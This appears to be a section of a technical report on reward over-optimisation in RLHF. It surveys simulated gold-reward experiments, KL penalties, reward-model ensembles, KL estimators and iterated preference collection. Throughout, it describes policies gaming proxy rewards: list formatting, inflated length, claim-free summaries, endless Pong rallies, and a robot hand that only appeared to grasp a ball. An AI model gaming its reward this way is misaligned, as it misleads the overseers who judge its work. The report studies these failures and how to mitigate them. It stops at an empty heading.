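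### Assuming the worst plausible reward

The same kind of pessimism can apply to the reward model. Training can score each response by the lowest reward that is plausible given the preference data, rather than using a single set of scores.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, set this up as a contest. The policy tries to maximise its reward, while an adversary picks a reward model that keeps the policy's average reward low but also keeps the loss on the preference data low. If labellers have compared only A and B in the running example, a reward model that scores C at −3 fits the data as well as one that scores it at 6. The adversary chooses the model that scores C at −3, so the policy no longer gains by producing C.

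The resulting guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy that one might have wanted. The shortfall in true reward is at most of the order

$$C_{\text{cov}}^2\,\sqrt{\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}/N},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}$ measures the complexity of the class of reward models, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is larger the less well the preference data cover the other policy's responses. Four times as much data halves the bound. If the coverage constant doubles, it takes sixteen times as much data to make up for it.

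This result is stronger than the KL bounds because it concerns the true reward directly, but it also needs stronger assumptions. Labellers must choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with some true reward, and that reward must belong to the class being considered. Consistent mistakes by labellers would violate these assumptions. The guarantee is also vacuous for policies that the data do not cover. The method treats an excellent response unlike anything in the preference pairs as cautiously as it treats an exploit.

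Liu and colleagues build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the closed form in reverse. Every policy is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the preference pairs can train the policy without a separate reward model. In practice, the worst-case objective then amounts to the DPO loss plus a term that makes the policy imitate responses the data cover well, such as the preferred ones.

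In a small example of theirs, there are three responses and the data contain one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of $a$ and $b$, so a policy that gives half its probability to $a$ and half to the untested third response achieves a perfect loss. Adding the imitation term to the loss moves all the probability to $a$. They also report that their method beat plain DPO when they trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models.

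*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a reward model that returns a whole distribution of possible rewards for each response. An adversary may shift that distribution towards lower rewards but pays β for every nat of the shift. The worst case is an effective reward that replaces the score in the ordinary objective:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big], \qquad\text{which for a normal distribution is}\qquad \tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

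Suppose the model gives C a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 3 and is certain about A and B. At β = 0.5 the effective reward of C is $6 - 9 = -3$. That happens to be its true value, and the optimal policy reaches a true reward of 1.65 although nobody has labelled the exploit. The deduction grows as β shrinks, so it is largest where the KL penalty offers the least protection. (The paper uses one β for both purposes to keep things simple, and notes that the two need not be equal.)

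A consistently Bayesian treatment would instead raise the effective reward of uncertain responses. If one extends the reading of Korbak and colleagues to an uncertain reward by averaging the evidence $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reward's possible values, high values dominate the average, and the effective reward becomes $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is 15 for C. The Bayesian account explains the form of the penalty, but on its own it would make a policy favour the responses whose rewards are most uncertain.

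Such a distribution usually comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately to do the same job. The formula covers familiar ways of combining their scores, approaching the average when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. The variance estimate is a weak point, with a typical relative error of about 71% for an ensemble of five.

Above all, the method needs uncertainty estimates that are high where the reward model is wrong. An ordinary reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry loss gives no uncertainty estimate, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that training on hard labels, which treat a 51% preference like a 99% one, makes calibration worse. Ensemble members can also make the same mistake. If their scores for C had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, its effective reward at β = 0.5 would be 5, and the optimal policy would produce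 the exploit 57% of the time.

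## Simulated experiments on the strength of the KL penalty

Theory bounds how far the true reward can move at a given KL divergence, but it does not predict where in a training run the true reward will peak, or whether a larger β will raise that peak. To find out, researchers have to measure the true reward at many points in many runs. Neighbouring points differ only slightly, so each measurement takes many human comparisons, and the experiments soon become too expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the human labellers with a reward model.

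### A reward model in place of people

The experiments defined the true reward as the score from the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. A model used this way is called a gold reward model.

The rest followed the usual steps of RLHF. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

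With this design, measuring the true reward only requires running a model. The reward model's error on any response is the difference between its score and the true reward. Researchers can also vary the size of the proxy, the amount of data or β while holding everything else fixed.

The design leaves out errors in human labels. In a real project, labellers may prefer the wrong answer, and the reward model may mispredict their preferences. Only the second error exists here, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. If the people behind the gold model's training data liked flattery, a policy that learned to flatter would look like a success. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. Their gold and proxy models were all built on GPT-3, so they may share blind spots that people do not have,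 in which case the experiment would understate over-optimisation.

### The shape of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gold reward well when distance is measured as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

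The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and vary with the proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

The gold reward peaks where its derivative with respect to $d$ is zero. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$ gives $d = a/2b$ and a peak gold reward of $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$ gives $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and a peak of $b\,d$.

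If best-of-n has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples per prompt. It falls back to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. If reinforcement learning has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 when $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, or about 20 nats. It falls back to zero at about 148 nats, which a long training run can reach.

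In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, while $b$ shrank as the proxies grew. Small changes in $b$ have large effects because it appears in an exponent. If $b$ falls from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example, the peak moves from 20 nats to 41 and the best gold reward rises from 1.8 to 2.2.

The best-of-n formula also held beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. They chose it by trying several forms on the same data, and its slope is infinite at zero, so it probably fails at very small KL distances.

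Other results from these experiments bear on how to set a penalty:

- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and for the same amount of over-optimisation. A safe budget for one method is therefore no guide to the other.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
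- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Passing over the same comparisons four times did not help, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran all these experiments with β = 0. They tested the penalty separately, on a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a larger β, the policy settled at a smaller KL divergence from its starting point, but its gold reward there was the same as that of an unpenalised run at the same divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping and did not shift the frontier, the best gold reward available at each KL divergence.

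The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. Theory predicts this, since the optimal policy for the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. But the gold reward at a given divergence did not rise, so the extra proxy reward was all error.

A penalty that acts like early stopping can still be useful, because developers without a gold model cannot see when the peak has passed. But choosing β is then as hard as choosing when to stop. The fitted curve gives a rough estimate of how much gain a wrong choice loses. At $s$ times the best distance, the share of the peak gain that remains is $s(1 - \log s)$, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. A policy that stops at half the best distance (a quarter of the KL divergence) keeps 85% of the gain, while one that goes to twice the best distance keeps 61%. If the curve holds, a penalty that is somewhat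 too strong loses less of the gain than one that is too weak by the same factor.

The researchers caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default ones. Their runs without an explicit KL penalty were also constrained, because they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit also slows the growth of the KL divergence from the reference policy. It seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers do not know why.

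A newer experiment is at least as discouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built on Qwen3-14B, with the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. The policies exploited the judge in similar ways at every KL penalty weight tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). Well-timed early stopping should have done better, so perhaps even the largest weight was too weak for the scale of this judge's scores.

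### When a small penalty did help

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They reproduced the gold-reward setup with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. In some experiments, they randomly flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among labellers.

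They trained five proxy models instead of one, using the same data but different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two methods are conservative because a response needs a high score from all five models to do well.

With best-of-n and noisy labels, the ensembles ended about 75% above the average single proxy, and the conservative versions showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the conservative ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single proxy needed β = 0.2 and lost significant performance.

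With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when the training subtracted the variance. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding responses that some of the models overrated, and subtracting the variance seems to have discouraged this.

A full ensemble takes several times as much compute as a single reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold reward with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. In this setup, three small scoring layers on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models.

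### Exploits that every reward model likes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for mistakes that all members of an ensemble share, using reward models trained on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. This gave 25 reward models per size and task, which they could group into ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model or ensembles whose members did not.

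All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but they disagreed on optimised responses. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles that shared a pretrained model. In best-of-n sampling for summaries with the largest reward models, the separately pretrained ensembles beat the reference policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles sharing a pretrained model and 85.3% for single models.

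Ensembles did not prevent some exploits during reinforcement learning. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length and copied more text from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes few claims can contain few errors.

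Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate alike. Some of these exploits began as slight preferences in the data. For example, labellers somewhat favoured longer summaries, and training greatly amplified that preference. The lists are harder to explain because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

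### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement between Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues is only apparent. Gao and colleagues compared gold reward at equal KL divergence, while Coste and colleagues mainly compared final gold reward after 3,000 steps. A penalty that merely ends a run early would not change gold reward at a given KL divergence, but it would improve the final gold reward. The single-proxy runs in the Coste experiments fit that description well, since a strong enough penalty prevented the decline in gold reward but also ended its improvement too soon.

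Their ensembles changed the reward itself by deducting points for disagreement. This lowers the scores of exploits that only some members overrate, which probably moves the peak further out, so a weak penalty is enough to stop the run before it reaches the peak. On this reading, the ensemble improved the frontier and the penalty determined the run's position on it, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly describe KL penalties and more robust reward models as complementary.

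The contrast between the two ensemble studies probably comes more from the kinds of error in the reward models. Randomly flipped labels do not favour any style of answer, so models with different seeds are likely to fit them differently, and their disagreement reveals the errors. Human labels contain consistent biases that every member learns. The simulated experiments with noise may therefore have tested ensembles on the type of error they handle best.

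Eisenstein and colleagues also trained longer, running each penalty strength roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the reward and KL divergence during training. A policy measured partway through training may not yet produce the highest-scoring responses possible at its KL divergence, so it can look safer than a converged policy with the same divergence.

Finally, the judges differed. Eisenstein and colleagues used both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a separate language model, PaLM 2, that was not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more over-optimisation, which supports the worry that a judge too similar to the proxy will miss some of the proxy's errors. No experiment has varied all these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement.

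Where a reward model's errors occur matters, as well as how many it makes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared hypothetical proxies that reversed the ranking of either the best or the worst responses. Errors among the best responses did little harm at small KL divergences but made the win rate collapse at large ones. Ranking the best responses accurately was enough to guide training well. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing β.

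### Methods with the penalty built in

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows that over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has β in its loss.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of the KL penalty coefficient β. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the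 KL divergence, did about as well.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found the same pattern with a gold reward model as the judge. Performance peaked after training on 30–40% of the data, and reweighting the training examples kept performance from falling later.

IPO held up better than DPO, possibly because of its loss. Let the margin be β times the difference between the log ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can increase the margin indefinitely whatever the value of β. IPO's loss is the squared distance of the margin from 1, so it penalises margins above 1. SLiC's loss is flat beyond a margin of 1, so it neither rewards nor penalises further growth, and SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO.

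Size helped too. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest trained with IPO hardly did so at all.

Rafailov and colleagues found that response length alone predicted the reward implied by the trained policy better when the model was small or was held close to the reference. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on the simplest features. This finding complicates the idea that staying close to the reference is always safer. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

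### Other ways to measure distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Very rare responses therefore become very expensive.

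In the example from the start of the report, one response in ten is good and scores 3, while one in 10,000 is an exploit that scores 5. A policy that produces only good responses has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a square root of chi-squared divergence of 3. For a policy that produces only the exploit, these values are 9.2 and 100. With a KL penalty, the good policy beats both the exploit and the reference policy when β is between 0.29 and 1.3. If the penalty is instead λ times the square root of chi-squared, the good policy beats both when λ is between 0.021 and 1. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit is about ten times as large for λ as for β. But if the exploit appears in one response in 20, no value of λ works, just as no value of β did.

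Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ on the reference policy's responses. With each gain Δ divided by the standard deviation σ of that reward under the reference policy,

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

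If ρ = 0.8 and a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. Developers can estimate everything on the right-hand side without knowing the true reward of the new policy's responses. But the theorem does not guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists.

In their RLHF experiment, again with a gold reward model, the chi-squared penalty had a small advantage over the KL penalty. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. This difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results across five random seeds (0.27), but the chi-squared results were much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. These results are for the best coefficient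 found for each penalty, which developers without a gold model could not identify so easily. The researchers did not train a policy directly on the gold model for comparison, because enough optimisation exploited that model too.

They also propose comparing occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. An ordinary penalty compares only the choices made in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, one policy made choices close to the reference policy's, usually giving slightly less insulin, but over time it moved patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Training with the best KL penalty on choices gave a score of −73.4, slightly below the reference policy's −72.6, while training with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6.

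The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

### How the penalty enters the training code

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the KL divergence from samples. Two common per-token estimators are K1, the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and K3, which is $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, where $\rho$ now stands for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. K3 has the same average as K1 but varies less. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO usually does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models.

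These choices are not interchangeable. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence, and that several open-source projects make this mistake. The policy affects both the probabilities used in the estimate and which responses are sampled, but automatic differentiation misses the second effect.

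Putting K1 in the loss applies no penalty. Suppose a policy produces response A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The loss pushes A's score down with strength 0.2 each time A is sampled, and B's score down with strength 0.8 each time B is sampled. Since $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.2 \times 0.8$, these opposing pushes cancel on average and only noise remains.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

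| Estimator | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, for each token | Stable |

K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was about 6% on mathematics problems like those in training and 19% on science questions.

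These experiments used answers that a program could check, so they don't directly test over-optimisation of a learned reward model. But the reversed divergence looks like a poor defence against rare exploits. Suppose a policy gives half its probability to the one-in-10,000 exploit and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. Treating the response as a single token, the ordinary divergence is 3.9 nats and rises as the exploit gets rarer. The reversed divergence is 0.69 nats however rare the exploit is, because it mainly penalises a policy for abandoning what the reference policy does and hardly penalises it for adding something new.

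The choice of KL estimator also affects the distances shown in the graphs. Coste and colleagues plotted the average of half the squared log ratio, because K1 is noisy and can be negative. If every response had a log ratio of 10, the true divergence would be 10 nats, but this estimate would be 50. Their distances are therefore not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. An experiment that finds a penalty useless is also hard to interpret without knowing which estimator was used and where in training it was applied.

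### What a strong penalty costs

When a program checks the answers, there is much less over-optimisation to prevent, and the penalty's drawbacks are easier to see. Larger values of β gave lower scores in the runs by Shah and colleagues, although a very small penalty (β = 0.005) stabilised training when the responses came from outdated versions of the policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs for reasoning models omit the penalty, on the grounds that better reasoning may require moving far from the initial model. The paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy but does not fix the proxy.

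With a learned reward model, moving the reference policy may recover some of the lost improvement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaced the reference with the current policy, so that the penalty applied only to movement since the last reset. This worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start, and better than lowering β in stages around the original reference. The paper's explanation is that each new reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, waiting longer between resets gave more gold reward for the same KL divergence. However, if a reset came after the policy had learned an exploit, the exploit would become part of the new reference, and the penalty would discourage the policy from unlearning it.

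The best strength for the KL penalty also depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to fit a law that includes both the KL budget and the number of comparisons. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in their results, for best-of-n and for policies reweighted directly by the reward. Since more comparisons make the proxy more accurate, a β chosen for a small dataset will probably be too high for a larger one.

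## Simulated experiments on collecting fresh preferences in rounds

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but the choice of responses to compare also matters. The simplest way to target the reward model's mistakes is to have labellers compare responses from the policy that has just trained against it. If the policy has found an exploit, its responses will contain that exploit, so nobody has to search for it.

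A thousand pairs from the reference policy would probably contain no examples of an exploit as rare as the earlier one-in-10,000 example. Once training has raised the exploit's share to a half, about 500 of a thousand new pairs will compare it with a different kind of response, and each correct label will lower its score. But if the policy writes the exploit 99% of the time, only about 20 pairs in a thousand will make that comparison, and in nearly all the others both responses will use the exploit.

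### Reward models fixed in advance

Before RLHF was widely used on language models, researchers already knew the danger of fixing a reward model in advance. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, using people's comparisons of short video clips. They normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. When they collected them only at the beginning, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endless rallies.

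In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from finished runs and trained new agents against them. In some games the predicted reward climbed while the real score stayed low. Those reward models had been updated with fresh comparisons throughout an earlier agent's training, so correcting one agent's exploits had not stopped the next agent from exploiting them.

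Fresh comparisons help only if labellers can recognise the exploit. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand from the 2017 work that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The same labellers, given the same view of the hand, would have rewarded the trick again in further comparisons.

### What extra rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the value of iterated RLHF. With one reward model, the gold reward at distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) is $d(a - b\log d)$. Now split the same distance into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on the current policy's responses before each one. Every round covers a distance of $d/k$, so the total is

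$$R_k(d) = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The extra rounds therefore add $b\,d\log k$. The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, so that each new reward model is as good around the current policy as the original was around the starting policy. It also assumes that distances add up from round to round. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their unpenalised runs, in which the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew at a steady rate.

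With the earlier illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 1.8, about 20 nats from the start. Four rounds covering the same total distance would add $0.4 \times 4.48 \times \log 4 = 2.5$, for a gold reward of 4.3. Each round would move the policy only 1.3 nats from that round's starting point. The peak would also be further out, because each round could safely go as far as the single round did.

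The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds, since it would then predict unlimited reward at a fixed distance. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance per round, but do not know what that minimum is. Mroueh's bound gives a rough ceiling. If the gold scores are sub-Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, no policy 20 nats from the reference can gain more than 6.3 points, and the formula's prediction exceeds that at 13 rounds. The problem arises because the curve has infinite slope at zero, and splitting the path into ever shorter rounds reuses this steep beginning, which is the least supported part of the curve.

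The term $a\,d$ doesn't contain $k$, so extra rounds leave the error it represents untouched. Gao and colleagues identify this with regressional Goodhart. If noise and true reward vary equally in the scores, half of any gain in proxy reward is real, whether the policy makes that gain in one round or in four. A new reward model with the same amount of noise has different lucky responses, but the policy selects for luck at the same rate. (If the new labels also made the reward model less noisy, $a$ would improve, but the derivation assumes that it doesn't.)

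### Four rounds with small models

Gao and colleagues did not test multi-round training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a gold reward model as the labeller. They used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues, and took their instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, with a 160-million version for comparison.

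In each round, the latest policy produced pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the labels, always starting from the same checkpoint, and trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran four rounds of every setting, with eight random seeds in all but one setting.

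β was only 0.0001. At 200 nats, a penalty that weak deducts 0.02 points from the average score, so the experiment tests fresh comparisons with practically no help from the KL penalty.

Over-optimisation was severe in the first round, and the gold reward was negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original checkpoint kept a positive gold reward at that divergence, however the researchers combined the preference data. The benefit of iteration depended on what carried over from one round to the next.

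### Keeping the old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues tried three training sets for the reward model: the latest round's comparisons alone, the comparisons from all rounds, and a fixed-size sample from all rounds.

The best evidence that freshness matters comes from using the latest comparisons alone. The fourth reward model then learns from 1,000 comparisons, exactly as many as the first, and the policy restarts from the same checkpoint. Only the source of the responses has changed. Even so, the fourth-round policy kept a positive gold reward at distances where the first-round policy had collapsed. (This was the setting with only four seeds.)

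Combining all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. The sampled training sets contained the same variety of responses as the combined set but were a quarter of its size by round four, and they did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Ensuring that each instruction appeared exactly once in the sample made little difference. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having more data, which is also Wolf and colleagues' explanation.

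The datasets were small enough that their size mattered a great deal. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed at least about 2,000 comparisons. That minimum may not apply exactly to these models, but a developer who discards old comparisons would stay at 1,000, while one who keeps them would have 4,000 by the fourth round. A single round with 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would have been a useful control. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the lead came from collecting the comparisons in rounds.

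Old comparisons probably also help because a policy that restarts from the original checkpoint begins with ordinary responses, and a reward model trained only on a heavily optimised policy's output has to extrapolate to them. But keeping every comparison means that the compute needed to train each new reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Combining the old reward models

Developers could instead keep the old reward models and combine them. Wolf and colleagues compared the latest reward model with the mean of all the models' scores, the lowest score, and a single model made by averaging the models' parameters.

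With 70-million-parameter proxies, these combinations reached about the same gold reward as the latest model alone up to roughly 50 nats, and averaging scores or parameters didn't significantly improve results overall. All of them improved on the first round, but none matched the reward model trained on all the comparisons. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the mean and the lowest score both did much better and came close to that model by round four.

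Each member of these ensembles learned from a different policy's responses, whereas the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all learned from the same data. The older members' training data therefore didn't include the later exploits. Suppose the first reward model gives an exploit 6 points and the second, trained on data that labels it as poor, gives it −3. The mean is 1.5, only just below the score of a good response that both models rate at 2. The lowest score is −3, which puts the exploit far below that response. But when the lowest score is used, any one model that underrates a good response can suppress it. Small reward models make more such mistakes, which may be why this method gained so much from the larger size.

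### Where each round starts

The choice of starting policy caused the largest failures. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst, while the most reliable option was to restart every round from the original imitation-trained checkpoint, as Anthropic did when it collected comparisons weekly in 2022.

The continued policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The restarted policies improved every round. Both groups' comparisons were sampled in the same way, so the difference in results came from the starting point.

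Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that prolonged training had left the policy with too little variety in its responses. An update can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, so if they all follow the same bad template, even a perfect reward model has nothing better to reward. Correcting the reward model therefore removes the incentive for an exploit but does not bring back the responses that the policy has stopped producing. The fresh comparisons are also less useful, because both responses in a pair follow the template and the reward model cannot learn from the label that a normal answer would be better.

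A compromise is to start each round from parameters partway between the previous round's initial and final ones. Wolf and colleagues found that this produced steady average improvement, especially with the larger reward model. It still performed worse than restarting, and it could not recover the seeds that had over-optimised most. The researchers think it might match restarting over more rounds, because restarting also discards progress that the policy must then relearn. They suggest stopping a round early when the next one builds on its result. A stronger KL penalty should also help, since it would preserve more of the policy's original variety.

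### What remained after the fourth round

Some over-optimisation persisted after four rounds in every setting. The gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed, but the proxy still overrated responses far from the reference policy.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can obscure errors on the rare, high-scoring responses that training reinforces. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, the discrepancy fell as the policy's responses became more similar to the reward model's training data, then rose as they became less similar. This rise was fastest in the first round. Each new reward model scored a wider range of responses reliably, but the policy could still move outside that range.

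The statistic does not depend on which response received which score, so a proxy that ranked responses in exactly the wrong order could have the right distribution. The researchers also rescaled both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which hides any uniform overestimate. In the fourth round, reward models trained only on the latest comparisons had a consistently low discrepancy, yet their policies received less gold reward than policies whose reward models were trained on all the comparisons.

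More rounds might eventually remove the remaining error, but there is no proof that they will. Wolf and colleagues relate the question to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they will later face. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the responses of a policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining is known to converge to a stable model if the loss function is well-behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Policy training generally violates the second condition, because a slight change in the scores can change which response scores highest.

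Under the closed-form optimal policy, raising one response's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds against any other response by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At β = 0.5 that is a factor of 1.2, but at β = 0.0001 it is $e^{1000}$, enough to replace the policy's behaviour completely. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the changes are smaller. Still, a moderate KL penalty should make the policy change more gradually between rounds, and each reward model would then score responses closer to those it was trained on. Wolf and colleagues kept β fixed and did not test this.

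### How well the prediction held up

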